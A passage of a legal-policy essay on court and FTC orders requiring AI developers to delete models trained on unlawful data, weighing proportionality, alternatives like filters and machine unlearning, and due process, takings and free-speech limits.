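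Deletion also changes how lawsuits settle. If the "no bad bytes" rule applied in private suits, the owner of a single unlawfully used 500-word blog post could threaten OpenAI's main assets. OpenAI might pay far more than the post was worth to settle, which could encourage similar claims. Wilf-Townsend describes such payments as a kind of tax on the developer's continued existence. He is less troubled by bargaining when the plaintiff's data produced most of the model's value. In that case, the plaintiff can win a deletion order and then sell the right to enforce it, so a valuable model survives and the plaintiff gets most of the benefit. An agency can't properly make that deal, because it would be taking money to let lawbreaking continue. Wilf-Townsend therefore wants public enforcers to take extra care before destroying anything useful.

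Advocates of deletion reply that it deters because it is severe, and Goland writes that even massive fines have generally failed to fix privacy problems. Economic theory offers some support. If regulators catch only one violation in ten and set the penalty equal to the harm, a company will pay on average for only a tenth of the damage it does. In that case, the penalty should be ten times the harm.

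Wilf-Townsend accepts this reasoning but points out that it justifies only a limited multiple of the harm. By the same formula, a violation that did $1 million of harm would justify destroying a $78 million model only if regulators caught about one such violation in 78. Advocates can answer that nobody knows the true harm of a privacy violation, so the formula has no reliable number to start from. That answer is fair for a company like Cambridge Analytica, but it doesn't help much with the blog post, where any plausible figure for the harm is tiny.

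### Who else loses the model

Lee argues that deletion often misses the wrongdoer, who may be elsewhere in the AI supply chain, and harms innocent businesses that use the model for other purposes. In a typical chain, one firm collects the data, another trains a general model on it, a third fine-tunes the model and a fourth sells the result to the public. If a data broker gathered photographs unlawfully and sold them to a developer, destroying the developer's model would leave the broker with its sales revenue. Lee would still allow deletion where the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great, but expects many cases to fall short of that.

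The Rite Aid order went further than earlier ones by requiring Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received the images to delete any models they had trained on them. The Cybersecurity Law Report described this as expanding the penalty to third parties. The requirement makes sense if the concern is that the images will keep producing faulty matches elsewhere, but it is harder to defend as a way to take away Rite Aid's gains, because the recipients' models were not among those gains.

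Straub (2023), in Lawfare's *Algorithmic Disgorgement Is Bad for Science and Society*, objects that deletion "punishes society at large" by destroying valuable data and possibly scientific advances. Straub proposes making the offender release the wrongfully obtained data to the public instead. Releasing children's voice recordings or a record of someone's movements would be far worse than the original violation. The concern about lost science is more reasonable when it is about the model alone, and Wilf-Townsend argues that courts should count medical or scientific value as part of the public interest.

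Models with openly released weights raise a different problem, because anyone can download them. A court could order Meta, for example, to delete its own copy of LLaMA, but the order would not normally bind people outside the lawsuit. Wilf-Townsend refers to millions of copies held by others and tens of thousands of developers who have built software on the model. Deletion would hurt Meta but do little for a person whose private information the model reveals.

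Once a model's weights have been released, the developer can't undo their spread, which could be a reason to refuse a deletion order. But refusing would reward a defendant for spreading the harm more widely, and a developer that expected a deletion order might release its weights early to avoid one. Damages are probably the better remedy here, since the developer can still pay for the spread. Wilf-Townsend suspects that individual lawsuits may be unable to deal with the harm from open models.

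### Whether something less would do

Federal courts are supposed to grant an injunction no broader than necessary to cure the harm, so a judge should consider whether another remedy would work before ordering deletion. The main alternatives serve different purposes, and few both stop a harmful output and take away a wrongful gain.

| Remedy | Would it stop the harmful output? | Would it take away the gain from unlawful data? |
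|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs or outputs | Usually, but determined users may get around them | No |
| Further fine-tuning | Usually, with the same weakness | No |
| Machine unlearning | Partly | Partly, if the data's influence really goes |
| Compulsory licence | Only by making it expensive | Partly, through fees |
| Payment for unjust enrichment | No | Yes, if the court can value the gain |
| Model deletion | Yes, unless copies survive elsewhere | Yes, and often much more than the gain |

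Filters and fine-tuning suit use-based cases best. A filter is software around the model that blocks certain requests or answers, while fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the unwanted answer less likely. Both cost much less than training a new model. They resemble the repairs that come before a full recall on Lee's scale. Neither is guaranteed to work every time, so a judge would have to decide how often a model may fail before the company is in breach. A court might tolerate one leaked home address in a million answers, even though that leak could be disastrous for the person who lives there.

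A compulsory licence would let the company keep the model but require it to pay a fee whenever an output came close enough to the plaintiff's work. The company could then choose the cheapest way to reduce such outputs, and the court wouldn't need to dictate the engineering. *The Accession Insight and Patent Infringement Remedies* similarly proposes that courts refuse injunctions against infringers who have substantially improved a patented technology, and make them pay ongoing royalties instead. For text, it is hard to decide what counts as close enough. Wilf-Townsend asks whether 90% identical should trigger the fee, or 80%, and whether it matters which words differ. Licences also make more sense for copyright than for privacy, because a novelist may be happy with a payment per copy, but few people would accept one each time a chatbot disclosed their illness.

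Payment for unjust enrichment fits data-based cases more closely because it targets the gain directly. In a co-written article in the *Common Law World Review*, Jyh-An Lee (2026) argues for such payments when developers train generative models on data without authority. The data's owner receives money and the developer keeps the model. But the court has to value the data's contribution, which is the task Kaminski warns about. The remedy is also more useful to private plaintiffs than to the FTC, which can't use section 13(b) to collect the money after *AMG*.

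Machine unlearning looks like the ideal compromise, since it would remove the unlawful data's influence and leave the rest of the model intact. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), sort the methods into three families. Structural removal tries to delete the data's influence exactly. In one well-known version, the developer splits the training data into portions, trains a separate component on each, and later retrains only the component that used the disputed data. This gives strong assurance that the influence is gone, but it uses a lot of computing and storage, and the developer has to plan for it before training. Approximate retraining adjusts the finished model to weaken the data's influence. Output suppression leaves the influence in place but hides it from users, much as a filter does.

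By the usual technical standard, unlearning succeeds if the altered model behaves like one that never trained on the data. Meeting that standard may still not satisfy privacy law, because patterns in the remaining data can point to the same person. Hutson and colleagues also cite research in which attackers learned about the deleted data by comparing a model before and after unlearning.

Cooper and colleagues had already given the general warning in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, first posted in 2024. They pointed out that a user can reintroduce forgotten information to a generative model by putting it in a prompt, and described unlearning as "only one approach of many" for policymakers. In 2026, Hutson and colleagues similarly called unlearning a partial remedy, to be used alongside limits on data collection and outside oversight. They wanted enforcers to match the remedy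 to the seriousness of the violation, from targeted unlearning up to deletion of the whole model. Hutson and Winters had earlier argued for using deletion widely, so this position brings one of the remedy's main advocates much closer to Wilf-Townsend. However, *Forget Me Not?* also warns against substituting an incomplete technical fix for accountability.

All the technical alternatives need someone to check that they work. Judges may not want to supervise a company's filters for years or resolve disputes between experts about whether information has really been removed from a model. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), a framework for cases about social media and chatbots, recommends an independent monitor with the authority to audit the company. A monitor would do some of the court's work, and a large developer could easily afford one, but a small developer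 might not be able to. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a court may sometimes choose deletion just because it is easier to administer. Deletion may also be cheaper for a small company with a narrow model and poor records.

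## Whether due process, property or free speech limits deletion

No company contested any of the FTC's ten deletion orders, so none led to a constitutional ruling. Scholars have not resolved the constitutional question either. Wilf-Townsend analyses statutes and the law of injunctions, while constitutional writing about AI mostly deals with disclosure rules, limits on releasing model weights, and liability for what chatbots tell people. A company that contested a deletion order would have to argue from rulings on other subjects, including pesticides, tax software, gun accessories and an adult bookstore, and how those rulings apply to a model is a matter of inference.

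### Due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking a person's property without due process of law, which includes fair notice. A company's best authority is *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a punitive damages case in which the Supreme Court said that people must have notice of both what conduct is punishable and how severe the penalty may be. The FTC Act and COPPA don't mention loss of a model as a penalty. Goland also points out that FTC commissioners had historically voted to let violators keep technology built on ill-gotten data. A company that trained a model in 2017 could reasonably have expected only a fine and an order to delete the data.

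This argument has grown weaker with each order. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel warned companies on the law firm Debevoise's data blog that regulators might require them to destroy models. One of their examples was a firm that uses its employees' résumés, without telling them, to train a tool for screening job applicants. A company that ignored such warnings can hardly claim surprise, though it can fairly say that a settlement binds only the parties who signed it, and that none of the ten orders is known to have destroyed a large general-purpose model.

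The FTC could also answer that an injunction is not a penalty, so *Gore* does not apply. Judges have always shaped injunctions after the fact to stop a continuing harm. That answer is convincing if the model is still disclosing private information, but less so if officials have defended the order as a way to frighten other companies.

An order must also be clear enough to obey. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against a medical testing laboratory that had exposed patients' records. The order required a "reasonably designed" data security program. It did not prohibit any specific practice, and the court thought no judge could tell whether the company had complied.

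An instruction to delete a named model easily passes that test. The FTC's usual "in whole or in part" wording is mostly clear too, even if the company has to search its records to apply it. The wording is less clear for models derived indirectly from customers' data. Suppose a company used an affected model to generate synthetic images, then trained a second model on those images. The second model was not trained on customers' faces, and the order does not settle whether the company developed it "in part using" customers' data. A company that guesses wrong risks penalties for violating the order, so an enforcer should name the models or define when one model counts as derived from another.

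Timing matters more for deletion than for most injunctions because nobody can restore a deleted model if no copy survives. Courts decide how much process is due under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) by weighing the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest. Because deletion can permanently destroy a valuable asset, this test suggests holding a full hearing first. Yet a contested FTC order normally takes effect sixty days after the company receives it, even if the company has appealed, unless the Commission or a court grants a stay. A sensible judge would order the company to stop using the model and lock up a copy of the weights until the appeal ends. The weights are a file, so storing them costs little, and this order would protect the public nearly as well as deletion. Copyright law already lets courts impound infringing articles during a lawsuit.

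### Who must hold the hearing

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The remedy was the most important factor. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that penalties are meant to punish, so they are a matter for courts of law. Courts of equity historically sat without juries and typically gave nonmonetary relief such as injunctions.

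Model deletion looks much more like an injunction than a fine, so a company probably has no right to a jury under *Jarkesy* when deletion is the only remedy sought. The company could reply that destroying a whole model over a trivial amount of data is punitive. That argument is reasonable against a "no bad bytes" order but weak against an order to shut down a model that leaks medical records.

A more serious threat to the FTC's own orders came in March 2026 from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Judge Jones (2026), in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, set aside a twenty-year order that restricted how Intuit could advertise its products, including the tax software TurboTax, as free. Intuit had not asked for a jury but argued that the Constitution reserves such disputes for federal courts. The panel agreed because a deceptive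 advertising claim targets the same conduct as the old common-law actions for fraud and deceit. The panel considered it irrelevant that the FTC's only remedy was an order to stop.

Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum were both deception cases that the FTC handled itself. A company in their position could now make Intuit's argument, and most national firms could appeal to the Fifth Circuit because the FTC Act lets a company appeal wherever it does business. Other circuits may disagree with the ruling. The ruling also doesn't settle whether the argument applies when the FTC alleges an unfair practice rather than a deceptive one, since unfairness has a less obvious basis in the common law.

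In June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened *Jarkesy* somewhat in *FCC v. AT&T*. The case concerned penalties that the Federal Communications Commission had assessed against phone companies, including about $57 million against AT&T, over their handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the penalty procedure by eight votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court reasoned that the penalty orders bind nobody until the Justice Department proves the case afresh before a jury. That reasoning doesn't apply to an FTC deletion order, which becomes binding without a new trial. But the FTC can avoid this dispute by suing in federal court under section 13(b), where a judge decides from the start. If other courts follow *Intuit*, deletion will remain available but will probably become slower and harder to win.

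A company that settles gives up nearly all these protections. In FTC settlements, companies waive further hearings and judicial review. Jones distinguished earlier Supreme Court cases partly because the parties in them had consented to an agency's decision. But a company's consent doesn't cover outsiders, such as a hospital that licensed the model. The hospital never agreed to lose the model and got no hearing, although its claim would ordinarily be against the company for breach of contract.

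### Property

The government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A company claiming compensation for a deleted model would first have to show that the model's weights are property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides, and the agency used the data to consider competitors' applications. The Court found that this could be a taking of data Monsanto had submitted under a statute that guaranteed secrecy.

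In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) argues that trade secret law can protect model weights but other forms of intellectual property law generally cannot. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces the weights. Whether the weights contain a copy of somebody else's work is a separate question, so a developer could own no copyright in its model and still infringe a novelist's copyright by training it. A company also loses trade secret protection for its weights if it publishes them for anyone to download.

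Courts then ask whether the government has taken the property. Musser sets out two tests for regulations. Under the first, a regulation is a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. If some value remains, courts apply the *Penn Central* test and consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

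Deletion destroys the weights, but the company may keep its training code, its lawful data and what its engineers learned. Whether the loss is total therefore depends on whether a court treats the weights as a separate piece of property. The expectations factor is harder for the company to satisfy, because a company that knowingly trained on stolen data could not reasonably have expected to keep the resulting model.

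Most takings disputes over AI have so far concerned disclosure. Elon Musk's xAI challenged a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, claiming that the law would take its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because, as Musser reports, xAI had not shown that such high-level summaries threatened any secret. xAI has appealed, but even a win would be of limited use to a company facing deletion, because deletion does not reveal trade secrets to anyone.

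A closer comparison is the federal ban on bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In 2018 the government gave owners ninety days to destroy or surrender them, the same time Everalbum later got to destroy its models. Several owners complied and sued for compensation. A court dismissed their case in 2019 because the government may destroy contraband under its power to protect the public. An appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason, that nobody has a property right to be free from a valid prohibition. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that bump stocks were not machine guns and struck down the rule.

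The owners revived their case, and in June 2026 Judge Smith (2026), in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States*, let the manufacturer Slide Fire pursue compensation for more than 85,000 destroyed devices, which it valued at $350 to $1,200 each. The judge rejected the government's argument that ordering an owner to destroy something is not the same as seizing it. Slide Fire may also pursue claims for its patents and for the cost of the destruction. The ruling only allows the case to proceed, but the litigation suggests that a takings claim against model deletion would depend largely on whether the order was valid. A company that obeyed a valid order would probably get nothing, but it would have a plausible claim for the model's value if a court overturned the order after the company had obeyed it. That is another reason to keep a sealed copy during an appeal.

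Older cases point the same way. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down healthy-looking ornamental cedars, without paying for their value, to protect nearby apple orchards from disease. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), it let a state confiscate a car that a man had used with a prostitute, without compensating his innocent wife for her half. *Miller* resembles use-based deletion because the property itself endangered others. Data-based deletion is closer to forfeiture of the proceeds of a wrong, although a statute normally authorises forfeiture. *Bennis* weakens the position of a business that innocently built on somebody else's tainted model.

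*TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum about banning TikTok, argues that courts should give the old contraband exception more weight when they judge an owner's expectations. But a model trained on unlawful data is not contraband in the ordinary sense. No law forbids owning a face recognition model, and the company that made it could lawfully build a nearly identical one from licensed photographs.

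If deletion counts as forfeiture, a company might invoke the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, which the Supreme Court has applied to punitive forfeitures that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. But the Court has defined a fine as a payment to the government, in cash or in kind, and the government receives nothing when a company deletes a model.

### Free speech

The First Amendment objection depends on which part of an AI system the order reaches. Courts have protected source code, the program that people write. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held that the source code was speech because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it has no legal force, though other judges still cite it.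 In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

Weights are harder to describe as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mainly instruct a machine and that even a skilled engineer can't read meaning in billions of numbers. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though handing it to someone is the best way to teach them how it works. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, including for people who need the weights to use a model. A government can't ban a video game just because its machine code is unreadable, so a ban on weights could similarly violate these users' rights.

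Scholars disagree most about whether free speech rights protect a model's outputs. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that they do, because a company expresses itself through its choices about what the model will produce, users have a right to receive information, and users also create their own speech with the model. Peter Salib (2024) replies that nobody with constitutional rights is communicating when a chatbot answers. The developer has usually never thought of the particular answer, let alone endorsed it, and Salib compares treating it as the developer's speech to treating a child's speech as the parents'.

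The argument about users is the stronger one for a company facing deletion, because a judge doesn't have to decide who is speaking, and destroying a popular model plainly affects what its users can read and write. The argument is weaker if users can quickly switch to a similar model.

Courts have barely begun to address this question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, and that the case then settled. TechFreedom, in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), calls the ruling contrary to law and logic. More decisions should come soon. The Free Speech Center's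 *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

A judge may be able to decide a deletion case without settling these questions, because the order may not be aimed at expression. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York sought to close an adult bookstore for a year because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the closure did not call for First Amendment scrutiny. The law was about prostitution, the illegal conduct expressed nothing, and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a deletion order against a company that collected children's data without parental consent is a sanction for the collection, regardless of what the resulting model can generate.

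The comparison is weakened by the fact that the bookseller kept his books, while the developer loses its model. *Alexander v. United States* (1993) partly answers this objection. After a pornography dealer was convicted of racketeering based on obscenity offences, the government confiscated and destroyed his stock, including material that was not obscene. The Supreme Court held that this was punishment for past crimes, not a prior restraint (a ban on future speech). Developers also remain free to train a new model on lawful data, though at great expense.

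A developer could argue that the First Amendment protects its data collection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing, and said that creating and sharing information is speech. Cinnamon (2025), in *You Have the Right to Be Deleted*, examines how litigants have used *Sorrell* to challenge privacy statutes and defends laws that require companies to delete data. *Sorrell* helps a developer more against a privacy law that singles out certain speakers or messages than against a general ban on lying to customers. The developer would also have a stronger argument if someone else broke the law. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call that he had played no part in recording, although the call concerned a matter of public importance.

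An order based on a model's outputs is much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a state had unconstitutionally restrained future publication by shutting down a newspaper as a public nuisance for printing scandalous and defamatory articles. If outputs count as speech, deleting a chatbot because it defames people or gives offensive political answers would look like *Near*. Deleting a face recognition system that falsely identifies shoppers as thieves would look much less like it, if at all, because the store uses the match to decide whom to stop. Most of the free speech risk therefore comes from use-based deletion, and for the generative models that people talk to, requiring a filter would usually be legally safer than ordering destruction.

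Even a generally applicable order could face some scrutiny if a court found that it burdened speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that courts would probably review restrictions on hazardous models fairly deferentially, often under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. An order to delete a small specialised model for violating children's privacy should pass that test, but an order to destroy a general chatbot over a handful of photographs might not, for much the same reasons that make it disproportionate in equity.

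Officials could also use deletion as a pretext for suppressing speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote separately in *Arcara* that the case would be different if officials had used the nuisance law to close a shop because of the books it sold. A "no bad bytes" rule would make such abuse easy. Almost any model trained on a large part of the internet probably contains some unlawfully obtained data, so an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could usually find a lawful-sounding reason to have it destroyed.
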